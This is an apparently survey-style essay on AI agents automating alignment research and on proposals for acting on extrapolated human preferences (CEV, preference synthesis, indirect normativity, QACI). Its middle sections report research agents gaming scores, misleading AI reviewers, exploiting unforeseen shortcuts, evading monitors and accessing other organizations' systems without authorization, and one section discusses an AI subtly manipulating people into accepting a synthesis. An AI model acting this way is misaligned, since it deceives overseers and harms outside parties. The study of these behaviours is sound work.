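Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and training on correct answers would make the student right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

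The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how good their method was. Its performance on new kinds of task is better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one Wen and colleagues describe had scored only 0.78 in the original experiment. The researchers may therefore never have run this test on the method that reached 0.97.

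Anthropic says the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success. It hopes better methods for learning from a weak teacher could eventually train agents to evaluate research that has no such number. That would require the methods to work on very different tasks, and the results so far are mixed.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

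Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI models, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

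Both agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' first attempts, but gave them up after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such approach would work. A grader called this "proof by example". The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might try six tests for scheming, find no evidence of it, and conclude that the model was not scheming.

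AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

These reviews give little support to Leike's assumption that recognizing good research is easier than producing it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper.

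Chen and colleagues' main experiments and this one used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than the model. In one study, an agent got a score after each half-hour of training and could keep whatever raised the score, while in the other it had to decide for itself what counted as progress.

Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors might have preferred their own approaches. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose, as a possible bias, that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had found no answer.

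A second run on the question about tables, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, but it found realistic data, which the earlier agents had hardly used. Kirgis and colleagues' result describes the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for stronger models, with which they plan to repeat the experiment.

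### Where human direction still matters

If agents can raise almost any score people ask them to, choosing the right score becomes the harder part of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also choose the score. The researchers had an agent create new benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems, and varied how much direction a person gave it. A good benchmark had to be difficult for current models without being broken or unfair.

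Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to reveal much about Claude Opus 5, which scored 98 out of 100. With one sentence of direction, the agent made a benchmark about whether a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, and Opus 5 scored 83. With detailed instructions and hand-picked source material, it made a benchmark on the same subject, and Opus 5 scored 66. On another benchmark, the agent stopped making progress until a person gave it three concrete suggestions. A model used in the tests then scored 64, compared with 88 in a copy of the run that continued without them.

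Li and colleagues conclude that people help most when they give specific direction at the start. But the researchers supplied the detailed instructions and the source material together, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. The result without direction also comes from a single run.

Human direction helped much less in the studies where the agents already had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. But when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse.

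Reducing sycophancy on an established test is well specified, and agents already seem able to speed it up greatly. Alignment researchers also need tests that would reveal a scheming AI. Designing one is much closer to creating a benchmark from scratch, and harder to check. If a model passes such a test, the score doesn't show whether the model is honest or the test is useless.

### Whether the agents added danger

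These studies looked at how often agents cheated, which matters because a false result can lead people to trust an unsafe system. None of them compared an agent with the same researcher working alone, which is the measure of danger that the lower grade requires.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. Other agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that was reviewing their plans. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from these attempts.

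People also rerun experiments until they get a result they like, and nobody measured how often the 28 researchers would have done so. But even if people and agents cheated at the same rate per attempt, agents could cheat far more often per day because they make many more attempts. At a rate of 2.4%, a person who tried 20 methods would cheat about once in every two projects, while the agents did it 39 times.

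Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. When the researchers blocked some shortcuts, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these shortcuts, and that people still need to inspect both the agents' results and their methods.

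Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. In one run, an agent saved an access credential in the project's shared files, a careless mistake that a person might make too.

Researchers may have counted only some of the cheating. Li and colleagues collected records of 169 research runs that contained cheating, most of it inserted by the researchers. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. AI monitors had to identify the cheating commands. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of them on average. Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used to check their own agents, found about 55%. Their check was probably easier, since it only had to decide whether a run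 contained cheating. But if it missed half of the cases, the true rate of cheating would be nearly 5%.

Agents may also behave worse in groups. In its research on "AI organizations", Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Automated research usually relies on teams because much of its speed comes from running many agents at once.

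More serious incidents happened outside these studies in 2026, when agents from several laboratories acted on other organizations' computer systems without authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such incidents, some of which happened during tests that were supposed to be contained.

A researcher doing the same work would almost certainly have left those systems alone. The agents therefore did not meet the lower grade, which rules out doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done. They probably also broke Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, if the people using them cared about the damage. So it is no longer reasonable to assume that an agent adds no danger just because its task is harmless.

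The incidents don't show how often an ordinary research assistant would do the same. Some of the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, where breaking into a system can be the assigned task, and most alignment experiments involve nothing like that. But the incidents weaken one common defense of automated research, that people can contain the agents while they work. Leike's assistant needs no access to the open internet, and Byrnes assumed that an AI could affect the world only through its intended output, but these limits protect people only if the agents can't get around them.

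A researcher who reads a short program and runs it on a disconnected computer doesn't have to rely on the AI's good behavior in the same way. She gives up some speed, since the largest gains in these studies came from agents that worked for days with little supervision. Cutting off an agent's internet access may not reduce its performance much. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they did this in the work on sycophancy, though they tried it only once and the agents still had the shared guide to the literature.

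## What extrapolated preferences are

An assistant with the lower grade of alignment can rely on its user's habits because it never acts very differently from how she might have acted herself, but a system with the higher grade may have to settle questions that nobody has considered. People's present wishes are a poor guide to those questions because they can rest on false beliefs, conflict with each other, or not cover the case.

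*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example of a false belief. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his *decision* and uses *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

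Extrapolating is easy here because Fred lacks only one fact. It would be much harder if Fred were a hunter-gatherer and the question were how to program an AI. He would need years of education, which might turn him into someone his present self wouldn't recognize. But his present wishes still bear on the question. He wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

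Present wishes may also be morally mistaken. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of life in 2000, including interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expects that people today accept some practices their descendants will see as crimes. A powerful AI that enforced today's wishes could make those mistakes permanent.

He doesn't recommend that people treat their friends this way, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. He thinks a powerful AI needs different rules, since carrying out a fatal wish literally would be little better than murder. This exception is reasonable only if the AI extrapolates much better than people do.

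### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV starts from the volitions of everyone alive, not just those of the AI's programmers or of people they consider wise. Yudkowsky argues for this by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them to include everyone, so he applies the same rule to himself.

The AI would predict what people would want after four changes:

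- **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They think faster and better.** Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would prefer a simpler one after another week of thought.
- **They are more like the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
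- **They have grown up further together.** The AI models people arguing with and influencing each other, because someone who reflected alone in a cell might turn out quite differently.

People's wishes also govern the process itself. If Fred would not want a certain desire to count, the AI ignores it.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a person's extrapolated wish. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now.

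Wishes *cohere* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so this isn't a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose each side's weight is its share of the population times the strength of its wish. If 60% of people have a weak, muddled preference of strength 0.1 and 10% have a clear opposing one of strength 0.9, the smaller group outweighs the larger by 0.09 to 0.06.

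The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where people's wishes don't converge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI must not guess and should instead put the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in this sense.

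He has some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual errors, which more knowledge would remove, and hostile wishes tend to cancel out. Suppose that in a population of 100, two groups of 45 want to harm each other, and the remaining 10 want everyone to be safe. If all these wishes are equally strong, 45 people favor each attack and 55 oppose it. The AI might then block both attacks, even though 90% of the population wanted one or the other.

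However, the procedure doesn't guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky says that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the 20% who care about fairness. He still refuses to have the programmers write in a list of rights, because they would be imposing their own morality on everyone and would probably get some of the rights wrong.

He also partly withdrew his rules about coherence within two days of writing them, because if every change required broad agreement, people might never be able to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He came to see CEV mainly as a way to find out what procedure people would want, which might not be CEV.

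### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

Before an AI can extrapolate Fred's wishes, it has to know something about what he wants now. It could try to infer this from his choices, but Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone aren't enough to determine what he wants.

A person's behavior depends on both her preferences and the way she turns them into action, including her mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, and many combinations of preferences and mistakes would produce it.

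Suppose a researcher should run a tedious safety check every evening. Over 100 evenings, she skips it 80 times.

| What she prefers | How often she acts against her preference | Expected skips in 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| To skip the check | 20% | 80 |
| To run the check | 80%, because she is tired | 80 |
| Neither, she acts from habit | Never | 80 |

The first two rows give her opposite preferences but fit the evidence equally well, and another thousand evenings of it wouldn't help decide between them. An AI that believed the first would get rid of the check, while one that believed the second would run it for her every night.

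Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior (Occam's razor) may not reveal her preferences. For any explanation, there is another that is hardly more complicated, in which her preferences are reversed and she always aims for the worst option instead of the best. The explanation that she has no preferences and just behaves as she does may be simpler than a realistic account of her aims and weaknesses.

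Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior that the AI has to interpret. She might say she wants the check because her colleagues would approve of that answer. So the AI needs an assumption about how people err, for example that they usually tell the truth in private or put off dull work when tired. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, often successfully, but the AI's designers would have to supply them.

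An AI that only imitates the researcher doesn't need these assumptions, since all three explanations predict the same behavior. But an AI that tries to improve on her choices has to know which of them were mistakes.

### Synthesizing one person's preferences

Armstrong responded with a plan to look inside the person's thinking. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the host says that under this plan people build in the right assumptions and the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences. The resulting preferences are the "synthesized preferences" that the 2021 commenter gave as one version of the higher grade.

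The basic unit is a *partial preference*. When someone thinks "I won't go down that alley, in case I get mugged", she mentally compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores everything else. Armstrong proposes counting such comparisons as her preferences, each weighted by how strongly she feels it. He presents this as an assumption that designers choose, not a fact they could discover. The assumption gets around the result about behavior because it relies on people's thoughts, which can differ even when they act alike.

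To use a partial preference, the AI has to work out what the person's mental symbols refer to. Armstrong suggests testing this by prediction. If some pattern in her brain stands for being rich, it should vary with her bank balance and with related ideas, such as owning a large house.

At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of her preferences. The AI can fill in the rest by considering what she would think if asked a short hypothetical question. The questions have to be short because a long series could create new preferences instead of revealing existing ones. Armstrong would also give less weight to her reactions to very strange cases, such as what to do if plants were conscious.

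The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all situations, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up to get a utility function. Armstrong chose a utility function because he expects other kinds of preference to be less stable in an agent that can modify itself. Adding the groups often produces a compromise. For example, someone with both generous and murderous impulses might do charity work and play violent online games.

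People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish now or spend another month checking her results. Her desire for speed has a weight of 5, her desire to beat a rival has a weight of 3, and her desire to be thorough has a weight of 6. Publishing now wins 8 to 6. But she also wishes she were less competitive, which reduces the weight of beating her rival to 0.5, so waiting wins 6 to 5.5.

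A meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences, so a person's vague wish to live by some theory need not outweigh her love for a particular person. Armstrong also treats preferences about who she is with special care. If the AI just added them up, it might sacrifice one part of her identity for gains in others. He suggests it could instead give most weight to whichever part is least satisfied.

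Armstrong argues that even a rough version would rule out many disasters. For example, an AI might decide to keep everyone apart because human contact sometimes hurts. But almost everyone has strong preferences against total loneliness, and an intelligent AI trying to follow the synthesis would know this. The argument is persuasive for failures that people would easily recognize, provided that the AI is trying to follow the synthesis, but it applies less to subtle failures.

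The plan is far from finished. When Armstrong published it, he put the chance that it could lead to a safe AI at 10% or a little more. A later worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, led him to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He also expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, almost all would answer "no!" simply because a machine had told them. He considers letting the AI subtly manipulate people into accepting a synthesis known to be fairly safe. This would conflict with corrigibility as Christiano describes it, which requires an AI to keep people informed and in control.

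### How this differs from CEV

Armstrong's method describes one person at about one moment, while CEV describes what humanity might become. Both exclude a person's false beliefs. But if she is selfish or bigoted and has no meta-preference against it, the preferences Armstrong's method synthesizes for her will be selfish or bigoted too. Armstrong says he isn't looking for a philosophical ideal.

Suppose someone sees nothing wrong with keeping chimpanzees in cages, a practice Yudkowsky suggests later generations might condemn. Armstrong's AI would object on her behalf only if she already had stronger preferences that counted against the practice, such as a general dislike of suffering. An AI following CEV would also consider whether people would come to condemn it after learning more and growing up together. CEV can therefore correct deeper errors, but it relies on much less certain predictions.

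The two also differ on how to combine people's wishes. Yudkowsky includes this in the extrapolation, since people would influence each other as they grew, while Armstrong leaves it for afterwards. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utility by its intensity and adding up the results. One difficulty is that many preferences are about how other people live, such as a wish that they would adopt one's religion. He has suggested removing preferences for other people to be worse off before combining the rest, whereas Yudkowsky would leave that decision to people's extrapolated volitions.

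### Narrow value learning

Christiano describes a much more modest aim in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A *narrow* learner learns what a person is trying to do at the moment, whereas an *ambitious* one works out what she wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow. The narrow learner might learn that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that she wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. It may correct what she would recognize as errors, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones. If she asked it for zoo tickets, it would buy them without trying to predict her eventual views on chimpanzees.

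*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term slightly differently, to mean producing the behavior people want in one limited area without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Under either definition, the AI doesn't need a theory of the good life. Where a person's preferences are unclear, Christiano would be satisfied if the AI did at least as well as that person would.

Narrow learning may not be enough, because a very capable AI could make far better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use them. Christiano thinks narrow learning would still take people further than it seems. Some short-term goals are very general, such as staying in control of one's AI systems, gaining resources, or finding out what one really wants. An AI could pursue these with great ingenuity and leave the final aims to people. It could also help people think by catching mistakes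 they would recognize if they deliberated at length. With its help, people might make and carry out plans they could not manage alone, which is a form of bootstrapping.

Narrow value learning therefore fits well with the lower grade of alignment, but it doesn't make an AI safe by itself. "Staying in control" is very hard to define, as Armstrong's valet example showed. A narrow goal also leaves out most of what people value, which is dangerous if an AI pursues it without limit.

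### Whether idealization has one result

CEV and Armstrong's synthesis both need a procedure for deriving a consistent set of aims from a confused person. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that there are many such procedures, that they may give different results, and that nothing outside the person shows which is right. He is criticizing the ethical view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value.

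Carlsmith assumes that people don't have an exact goal written in their brains. If they did, one could improve their knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. On this assumption, the idealized person's values are the only standard, so there is no separate answer to check the procedure that produced them against.

Giving the person all the facts may help less than it seems. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't follow. The present Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. The larger mind might have seen something precious, or it might have become alien to him. Facts also don't settle how to weigh one value against another, which was the original difficulty.

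The order in which someone learns things can also affect what they end up preferring. Suppose a woman thinks she should give half of her spare money to other people. As part of her reflection, she will read a novel that makes a strong case for selfishness and spend a year nursing the sick. The novel will persuade her to give only 20% if she favors giving half or less when she reads it, but she will find it shallow if she favors giving more. Nursing will persuade her to give 80% if she favors giving half or more at the time, but she will find it merely unpleasant if she favors giving less. She will therefore end up at 20% if she reads the novel first and 80% if she nurses first.

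| Order | Share for others at the start | After the first experience | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then nursing | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Nursing, then novel | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Both versions of her have read the same book and done the same work, but in a different order, and neither has made a factual mistake. If each learns about the other, the first can say that nursing first would have made her sentimental, and the second that reading the novel first would have corrupted her. An AI acting on her idealized preferences would have to choose one order or give the two results equal weight, and neither version endorses equal weighting.

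She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as unsure about procedures as she is about charity. Leaving the choice to her idealized self is circular, because each of the two versions would approve of the order that produced it. Even brainwashing can pass this test. A person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would be glad it happened, since it led to more paperclips.

One reply is that the example has only two experiences, while a person who reflected for centuries might reach the same view by almost any route. Carlsmith allows that this is possible, but nobody has shown it.

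A better reply is that partial agreement may be enough. Both versions of the woman want at least 20% to go to other people and at least 20% to stay with her, so an AI could safely rule out any split outside that range. Carlsmith similarly argues that spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake for him, because few of his possible idealized selves would want to do it. This fits CEV well, because an AI that acts only where wishes cohere would do less as the possible outcomes differ more.

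Yudkowsky also answers the charge of circularity. Defining wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser is circular, so he asks what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then lets that improved self choose the next step. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a similar process, in which a person takes small steps and approves each one before going on, and Carlsmith found it reasonable to defer to. This prevents a sudden jump to a galaxy-sized stranger, but the order of the steps still matters, since the woman could have approved every step on either route.

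Carlsmith concludes that people can consult their imagined better selves but still have to decide how much authority to give them. The designers of an AI would face the same decision on behalf of everyone else. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting designs for CEV might lead to different final designs, and says he would be content with any final design that gave people a good place to live. The designers would then have to choose a starting point using their current, unextrapolated values.

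## Proposals for acting on extrapolated preferences safely

There are two broad ways for an AI to act on what people would want after reflection. People can reflect themselves and tell the AI their conclusions, or the AI can work out what they would have concluded. The first takes time that people may not have, while the second requires a precise definition of a process that will never take place.

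### Gaining time first

A staged plan postpones acting on extrapolated preferences. Developers start with an AI that only carries out set tasks, such as defending computer networks or helping governments detect dangerous AI projects. If this AI makes the world safe enough, people can spend years or even centuries deciding what to aim for, a period some philosophers call a *long reflection*. They attempt something like CEV only after that. Yudkowsky himself came to see CEV as a goal for a later AI rather than the first one.

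The first AI needs clear tasks and limits, but not a theory of ideal preferences. It gives people more time, which reduces the danger that hurried designers will build the wrong values into a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

However, the arrangement has to last. Suppose it has a 1% chance of collapsing disastrously each year. Suppose also that people's chance of choosing a good goal rises from 50% today to 70% after ten years of thought and 90% after a hundred.

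| Length of reflection | Chance of choosing a good goal | Chance that the arrangement lasts | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 years | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% | 33% |

With these figures, a century of reflection is worse than none. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the overall chance of a good outcome after a century would be 81%, so a long reflection needs an extremely stable arrangement.

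Whoever provides that stability will have enormous power. To prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, the people directing the first AI might have to watch laboratories and chip factories everywhere, and stop some projects by force. An AI that only follows its operators' instructions offers little protection if they decide to keep this power, or if they keep sincerely concluding, year after year, that humanity isn't ready. Sharing control among many governments would make it harder for anyone to seize power, but a government with a veto could also block the response to a violation. Yudkowsky included everyone in CEV partly so that people would have no reason to fight over the AI, but under a staged plan they would have a reason until the reflection ends.

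People may also reflect badly. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a reader suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are playing. Someone whose standing in a movement depends on certain beliefs has a reason to protect those beliefs from argument. If many people want to freeze their views like this, the organizers of a long reflection must either override them or accept that they won't reflect.

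### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

In *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), Christiano suggested leaving the reflection to a hypothetical person. He reasoned that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

The general approach is *indirect normativity*. A short entry titled *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version:

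utility of a world = how good I would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection

That article would also leave it to AI to work out how to compare actions, a question on which decision theorists still disagree. But "an idealized process" is no more exact than "if we knew more and thought faster". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced it with a mathematical construction:

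1. Researchers collect detailed data about one person's brain. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
2. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and let H use it.
3. H thinks for as long as it likes. It can create pleasant surroundings, add copies of itself or other people as colleagues, and simulate whole worlds.
4. H finally returns a number. The AI's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

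Nobody ever runs this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares such a definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which specifies one exact number even though nobody can count that far. An AI might be able to estimate it.

An AI can reason as if it controlled a number that a fixed calculation determines, even though nothing it does in our world causes anything in the hypothetical one. Suppose the people in the hypothetical use T to simulate our world, including the AI, and return 1 if the simulated AI treats people well and 0 if it doesn't. The real AI and the simulated one run the same program, so they make the same choice. If the real AI chooses to treat people well, the number is therefore 1.

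The construction addresses the danger that designers will write down an incomplete list of values. They only have to describe a person and a computer, and H can spend centuries on the rest. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution and said nobody would want to run an AI with it.

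### How the hypothetical can go wrong

Designers must decide what to include in the model of the person, and their choices can affect the model's moral conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but a person who could never be hungry might lose some sympathy for those who are. Designers must also choose whose brain to copy and how long to let the copy think. The essay argues that the proposal's technical decisions contain hidden moral choices, and that people have better intuitions about right and wrong than about how long a simulation should run.

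The setting may change the person as well. H begins alone with unlimited power over its surroundings. A commenter on Christiano's summary imagined H creating an attractive companion, then more pleasures, and putting off the work forever. Another thought it far too hard for one person to build a society of simulated colleagues and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano expected H to make a good working environment early on, but he agreed that values might change, since a person who discovers that they are hypothetical may start to care more about hypothetical people.

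If H and its colleagues are partly selfish, they could return high numbers only when the AI serves them instead of the people in our world. Judging the AI could also require simulating many possible Earths, some full of suffering, and H might be too decent to create them.

The AI may also gain influence over H, because H will take the AI's behavior into account once it starts to reason about the AI. The AI might benefit from being the kind of system that cooperates only if H sets an easy target, which would amount to bargaining with the people who define its goal. A commenter suggested that H should receive no input from the AI and should avoid simulating it until H knows how to do so safely. This seems sensible, but it relies on H noticing the danger before simulating the AI.

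### Whether an AI could reason about the answer

An AI can't use even a perfect definition if it can't work out what the definition implies. Christiano answers that people can already draw some conclusions about H, and are confident, for instance, that H would not approve of torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do should reach the same conclusion, and avoid torture long before it knows what H would say about harder questions.

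A commenter tested this argument by changing the definition. Suppose the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, which is a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. They define H as the model one would get by recovering the data from the hash. Mathematically, this picks out the same H and the same number. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that H would oppose torture, but an AI that has only the definition can't. So people's ability to reason about a definition doesn't show that an AI could do the same.

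Christiano's 2012 proposal had already included a fallback for an AI that can't do this reasoning itself. If the AI recognizes that people are good at predicting each other, it can borrow their methods or ask them. The same commenter doubted that an AI could connect people's answers to the formal definition without first having a usable model of a human. This remains a weak point, because the AI would need that connection from the beginning, when it has the least computing power.

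There is also no finished theory of how an AI should estimate the result of a calculation it can't carry out. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists this as an open problem. The best-known theory, logical induction, guarantees that an AI's estimates will eventually become good, but gives no useful limit on how long this will take.

An AI that can't yet estimate the number may still know that more computers would help. One commenter feared that it would turn the universe into computers to find the answer. Another proposed the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that has the right goal but doesn't understand it yet, and so might destroy things it would later realize it values. A third replied that an AI able to see why it should take over the world could probably also see that it shouldn't destroy the world. That may be true once an AI has worked out roughly what H wants,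 but the worry is about what it does before then.

Christiano later worked out a definition that uses more familiar situations. The AI considers many possible futures in which it protects people while they think. A person today can pass the decision to someone in one of these futures, perhaps herself next month, who can pass it on again. The last person in the chain says how good she wants her own future to be and what it should contain. These are ordinary people in worlds the AI might bring about, so predicting them should be easier than predicting a lone mind with an infinite computer.

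The chain can still pass through futures so unlikely that the AI has little reason to predict them well. The last person also has a conflict of interest, because reporting a bad mistake the AI made early on would lead it to choose another future, in which she may not exist. Christiano acknowledged that it isn't clear how to handle this.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment group Orthogonal, proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, which uses a short period in the life of a real person. The person receives a question at the start of the period and gives an answer at the end. The AI then works out what the person would have answered if the question had been different. This method requires neither a brain scan nor an infinite computer.

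Suppose a researcher agrees to open a file on Monday morning, read it, and save the best reply she can write by Friday evening. The real file contains only random characters, so her real reply doesn't matter. Developers start the AI the following week. Its goal refers to the two files, and it calculates the counterfactual answers in this way:

1. It finds the question file in its model of the world and separates it from everything else.
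2. It replaces the random characters with a real question, such as "How should an AI score its plans?"
3. It works out how the week would then have gone, with the same researcher, office and colleagues.
4. It reads the reply from the place where the real reply was.

Five days is too short to settle what humanity wants, but a reply can ask for another round. In the first counterfactual week, the researcher might write that she doesn't know how to weigh present people against future ones, and attach ten pages of notes, which the next question would include. After 50 rounds, she might return a scoring rule that gives 0.7 to one plan and 0.4 to another, and the AI would choose the first. The rule would draw on 50 weeks of work, though no version of her would have experienced more than one of them. *The QACI alignment plan: table of contents* lists this iterated process as a possible implementation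 of a long reflection or CEV.

The method avoids some of the strangeness of Christiano's hypothetical, because the researcher works in her own office and can go home in the evening. The AI also can't influence her by talking to her if her week ends before anyone starts it. But if she receives a sensible question, she can infer that she is in a counterfactual, because she knows that the real file would be random. In each round, she would have to keep working carefully after realizing this.

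Anything that doesn't fit into the file is also lost between rounds. If each round has a 1% chance of dropping or distorting something essential, the chance of avoiding any such error is about 61% over 50 rounds, but only about 0.004% over 1,000. Later versions of her could catch some mistakes, but they have only the notes to check.

### Finding a file in a model of the universe

The first step, finding the file, could be harder than an ordinary file search because the AI's model of the world might describe particles and fields, with nothing labeled "question". The file is a pattern on a disk, and parts of it may also exist in memory, in a cable and in a backup. If the AI changes the pattern on the disk while the researcher reads from memory, she sees the old random characters.

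*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a mathematical "carver" for this. Given a world, the carver returns many ways to split it into a piece of data and everything else. Each split comes with one method for finding the corresponding data in other worlds and another for replacing that data. Most of these splits would return garbage in a changed world. The hope is that the right ones work often enough to give a signal stronger than the noise.

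Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted carvings, and 100 of them find the researcher's true reply. Another 9,801 return unreadable data, which isn't counted. The remaining 99 return readable nonsense that favors one plan or the other at random, so their votes mostly cancel out, typically shifting the result by about 10 votes, compared with 100 for the true reply. But if 200 wrong carvings all returned the same readable answer, they would outvote the true reply. The method therefore works only if the wrong carvings are wrong in unrelated ways, and an adversary who understood this might try to make them agree.

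In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson turned the plan into a full mathematical definition, and they believe they have filled in most of the critical details. Critics can now more easily identify exactly where the plan fails. The answer is just as hard to compute as before, because the AI still has to predict a week of a person's life in enough detail to know what she would write.

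### PreDCA

In Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI considers how the person who built it or switched it on acted before it existed, and infers her goals from that. Nobody has to ask her anything or copy her brain.

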